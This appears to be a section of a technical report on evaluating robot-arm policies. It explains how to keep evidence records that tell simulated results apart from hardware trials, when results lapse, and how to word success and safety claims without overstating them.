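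All of these scores come from simulation, and there is less physical evidence about new conditions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* and RoboArena both tested general-purpose policies on physical arms in changed or unfamiliar scenes, but neither shows how far a particular policy's success rate will fall on an unfamiliar bench.

### Another robot, or the same robot later

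A policy may transfer to another robot more easily than the evidence about its safety does. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that a policy's knowledge of what a task means may carry over, while reach, payload, stiffness, braking and contact forces depend on the machine. A policy that recognises washers with one arm will probably recognise them with another, but the second arm may press harder or take longer to stop. Even a new gripper on the same arm changes the robot's weight, its view of the scene and the pressure it exerts, so the framework treats tools and loads as part of the robot's body.

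A result can also lapse while the robot stays where it is and nothing visibly fails. The framework lists the main causes:

- retraining or replacing the policy
- updating the controller, firmware or other software
- replacing or recalibrating a sensor
- changing the tools, loads or workspace
- changing the network or its security
- adding tasks, users or permissions
- discovering a new hazard or having an incident

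A lapsed result doesn't always require a full new trial. The framework recommends working out what each change could affect, then running a few targeted tests for a minor change or a new evaluation for a major one. At the bench, a replacement lamp might call for a check of picking accuracy, while a stronger gripper would require a new evaluation of injury risk.

A short physical check can detect a large drop in a robot arm's success rate. Suppose the arm normally succeeds 90% of the time, and each month the team repeats ten recorded starting conditions and treats the old result as void if six or fewer attempts succeed. If the true rate is still 90%, this happens by chance about 1% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the check detects the drop 83% of the time, but if it has fallen only to 80%, just 12% of the time. The check is therefore likely to catch a knocked camera but will usually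 miss gradual wear. These figures assume independent attempts, so the ten conditions should differ.

### What an evidence record contains

An evidence record links a claim to the test it is based on. In their survey of safety evidence, Kim and colleagues use the term "evidence boundary" for what a result supports and what it doesn't prove. A record needs enough detail for a reader to find that boundary. Twelve fields are enough for most claims about a robot.

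The table completes two records for the bench arm, one for a bounded hardware trial and one for a simulation. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Hardware record | Simulation record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In a bounded hardware trial, policy 14 moved dry parts from the bin to the tray in 90% of attempts | In simulation, policy 14 moved dry parts from the bin to the tray in 96% of attempts |
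| Evidence stage | Bounded hardware trial | Simulation |
| Policy and software version | Policy 14, controller 2.3 | Policy 14, controller 2.3 |
| Robot and sensors | Arm 2, rubber-padded gripper, wrist and overhead cameras | Models of the same equipment |
| Operating envelope | Dry metal parts up to 0.2 kg from a list of 400 kinds; bench 1 with its lamps on | The same parts and a model of bench 1 |
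| Limits in force | 250 mm/s, force limit on, fence closed, supervisor with a stop button, 20-minute sessions | 250 mm/s and the same force limit |
| How the team sampled conditions | 40 kinds of part drawn at random, three attempts each, parts tipped into the bin | All 400 kinds, 12 attempts each, random arrangements |
| Trials and interventions | 120 attempts: 108 unaided successes, 7 failures, 5 stops by the supervisor | 4,800 attempts: 4,608 successes, 192 failures, no interventions |
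| 95% interval | 81% to 95%, counting the attempts as 75 independent trials | 95.4% to 96.5%, for chance within the simulator only |
| Simulator version and agreement with hardware | No simulator used | Version 3.2. In the 120 hardware conditions, 114 simulated successes and 108 real ones |
| Untested conditions | Oily or heavier parts, full speed, other benches, a hand in the bin | The same, plus worn joints and camera faults |
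| What voids the result | A new policy, controller, gripper, camera position or lamp; six or fewer successes in the monthly check | Any of the software or equipment changes, or a new simulator version |

The hardware interval uses the correction for repeated parts, with a correlation of 0.3. The simulation covers every kind of part on the list, so it doesn't need this correction.

The agreement field should include individual trials as well as totals. Suppose only 4 of the 12 attempts in which the arm needed help or failed also failed in simulation. The overall success rates, 95% and 90%, look fairly close, but the simulator missed two thirds of the arm's unsuccessful attempts. If the simulator is a world model, this field should also give the highest level it has passed, from L0 to L4.

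Version numbers matter because small changes can alter a result long after the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists firmware, controller settings, camera placement, random seeds and staff procedures among the possible sources of such changes. Singh and colleagues add that a simulator's default settings, 3D models and graphics software may change between versions. Without the old versions and the scripts to run them, nobody can tell whether a new result reflects a better policy or a different simulator. If the force sensor's calibration file is lost, even a complete record of the sensor's readings may be useless for a claim about safe contact.

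The sampling field is easy to leave out, especially for a well-known benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports results on a 15% sample of LIBERO-Plus (1,506 tasks, one rollout each). Sampling is a reasonable way to save computation, and the paper states it clearly, but a reader who saw only the benchmark's name might compare the score with one from the full set.

The trial counts should come with a short description of what failed. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared three policies for flipping a pancake and putting it on a plate. One succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. Its main trouble was lifting the pancake afterwards. Another succeeded in 11 of 17 attempts but hit something in 2 of them. A table of success rates would have shown neither the lifting problem nor the collisions, which need different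 repairs.

### What RoboLineage records

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a working system that records many of these details automatically, although its main purpose is to trace how a policy came about. For each robot, the system stores a profile of the cameras, joint measurements, commands and timing. A task contract defines the steps of the task and what counts as success. The system links every recorded rollout to the decision to use or reject it for training, and a "dataset lock" fixes the list of rollouts before training starts.

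The resulting policy is linked to that list, the code that trained it and the policy it replaced. After testing, AI agents write a summary of successes, failures, safety problems and any decline from earlier versions. The last entry is a deployment ticket that records the decision to release the policy, hold it, return to an older one or collect more data.

If the bench arm began dropping washers after an update, engineers could use this history to check whether the new training data contained fewer washers. The twelve-field record isn't enough for this, because it identifies the policy only by version number. But a customer couldn't learn from the training data history which parts, speeds and benches a claim covers. A team using *RoboLineage* would also need to record in its evaluation summaries the operating envelope, the sampling method, the interval, the untested conditions and the changes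 that void the result.

There is some evidence that keeping such a history improves the robot. In tests on two physical tasks, one version of the system planned each round of data collection using records from earlier rounds, while another used only the current round. After three rounds, the version with the full history stacked cubes with 83% success, compared with 70% for the other, and opened a drawer with 79% success, compared with 67%. The researchers did not separately test whether the dataset locks or deployment tickets contributed.

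### How to word a claim

The developer should name the evidence stage in the claim itself, because people repeat claims without the records attached. "Policy 14 succeeded in 96% of simulated attempts" is still accurate on a slide or in a news story, while "Policy 14 is 96% successful" is inaccurate even if a footnote mentions the simulator.

The developer should also never add counts from different stages. Combining the two bench records would give 4,716 successes in 4,920 attempts, or 95.9%, which is almost exactly the simulated rate but would sound like a result that included the real arm. If the developer uses SureSim to combine the two kinds of trial, the claim should include the method's name and the number of physical trials.

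When a claim needs several kinds of evidence, it should go no further than the weakest necessary one. Singh and colleagues turn this into a formula. They grade the evidence on each matter as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and limit the support for a claim $D$ to

$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\min_{d\,\in\,\text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

where $\text{Rel}(D)$ is the set of matters the claim depends on and $e(d)$ is the grade for each.

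One of their examples is a hypothetical robot arm that does well in a large simulated test and in a comparison of matched real and simulated tasks. Somebody then claims that it can safely share a workspace with people. The evidence that ordinary task results transfer to the robot is moderate, but the evidence about contact forces, timing and deliberate attacks is weak. The safety claim is therefore weak too, and another million simulated rollouts wouldn't strengthen it. The tests do support a narrower claim about how policies compare on those tasks.

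The rule is consistent with the earlier safety argument for the bench arm, which combined two limits of 1 in 1,000 to get 1 in a million. The grades measure how well the evidence supports each step, not how small each probability is. If nobody has tested whether the two limits are independent, the 1-in-a-million figure has only weak support.

The grades are still judgements, and Singh and colleagues stress that the result isn't a probability of safety. Strong grades throughout don't prove that the argument is complete. The rule also fails if a developer leaves out an inconvenient matter, so the list of what a claim depends on needs to include a written reason for each omission.

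Applied to the bench arm, these rules would change three common kinds of claim.

| Overbroad claim | Problem | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| "The arm has a 96% success rate, based on nearly 5,000 tests." | All the counted tests were simulated | "In simulation, policy 14 succeeded in 4,608 of 4,800 attempts. In 120 matched conditions, it succeeded 114 times in simulation and 108 times on the arm." |
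| "The arm can handle any small part." | The trial covered one list of dry parts at one bench | "In a bounded hardware trial at bench 1, policy 14 moved dry parts in 108 of 120 attempts without help. The team drew 40 kinds at random from a list of 400, and has not tested oily parts or parts over 0.2 kg." |
| "The arm is safe to work beside. It had no collisions in testing." | Nobody was within reach, and a supervisor prevented possible collisions | "In 120 attempts at up to 250 mm/s with the fence closed, the arm had no collisions, but the supervisor stopped it five times. The trial doesn't show how often the arm would hit a person." |

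The supported claims are longer and less impressive. A company could reasonably advertise a short version, as long as it states the stage and the main conditions and links to the record.

### The burden of record-keeping

Even a laboratory with one robot and two students should have time to fill in this record, because the team already knows most of the entries on the day of the test. Those details would be hard to reconstruct a year later. Kress-Gazit and colleagues similarly note that scoring each step of a task adds work, but that the evaluator has to stand beside the robot anyway.

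*RoboLineage* reports the storage, working time and money its system required. Its structured records took up 68 kilobytes per rollout, less than 0.1% of the space needed for the raw data. Images stored for quick review took up about 22%, but the system can delete and regenerate them. Two trained operators compared the system with their laboratory's usual scripts and review sheets over 12 matched sessions. For 30 rollouts, the working time fell from 130 minutes to 54, and the AI services cost $11.60.

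Those savings come from automating a review that the laboratory already did thoroughly. A team that keeps almost no records would have extra work instead. The times also exclude the initial setup for each robot, and the system's developers made the comparison.

Automatic review also introduces errors. In 96% of 500 rollouts, the system correctly judged whether the task had succeeded, close to the 97% agreement between people. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, they could move a success rate by 4 points. With an open-weight model on the laboratory's own computers, accuracy fell to 82.5% on a smaller set. A small team could use automatic review to sort its training data, but a person should check the outcomes that support a published claim.

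The amount of detail to record can also depend on how the claim will be used. A student choosing between two checkpoints needs only the versions, the test conditions and the counts. A company that wants to put the arm beside a worker needs every field, and its safety case can then refer to the record.

### Stage labels are not grades

A more serious objection is that people will treat the stages as a ranking, with simulation near the bottom and hardware at the top. A company could then run a few careless physical trials just to get the hardware label.

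Suppose a competitor tests its own arm 30 times with one kind of part, chosen by the people who trained the policy, and reports 29 successes. The label "bounded hardware trial" is accurate, but with a correlation of 0.3 between the attempts' outcomes, the 30 attempts count as only about three independent ones for a claim about other parts. The bench team's simulation covers all 400 kinds and comes with 120 paired physical trials, so it is much better evidence about which parts the arm can handle.

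If a customer instead wants to know whether the gripper's pads wear through after a few dozen picks, the competitor's 30 real attempts may be more useful than any number of simulated attempts in which the pads never wear.

The stage label therefore has to appear with the sampling method and the counts. From the label, a reader can see which kinds of error are possible, such as wrong friction in a simulator or conditions left out of a small hardware trial. The sampling method and counts help the reader judge how well the team dealt with those errors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* takes a similar approach with its own scale, from T0 to T5. Each level applies to a particular combination of robot, task, surroundings, supervision and evidence, so the same arm could have a high level for dry washers behind a fence and none for oily parts beside a worker.
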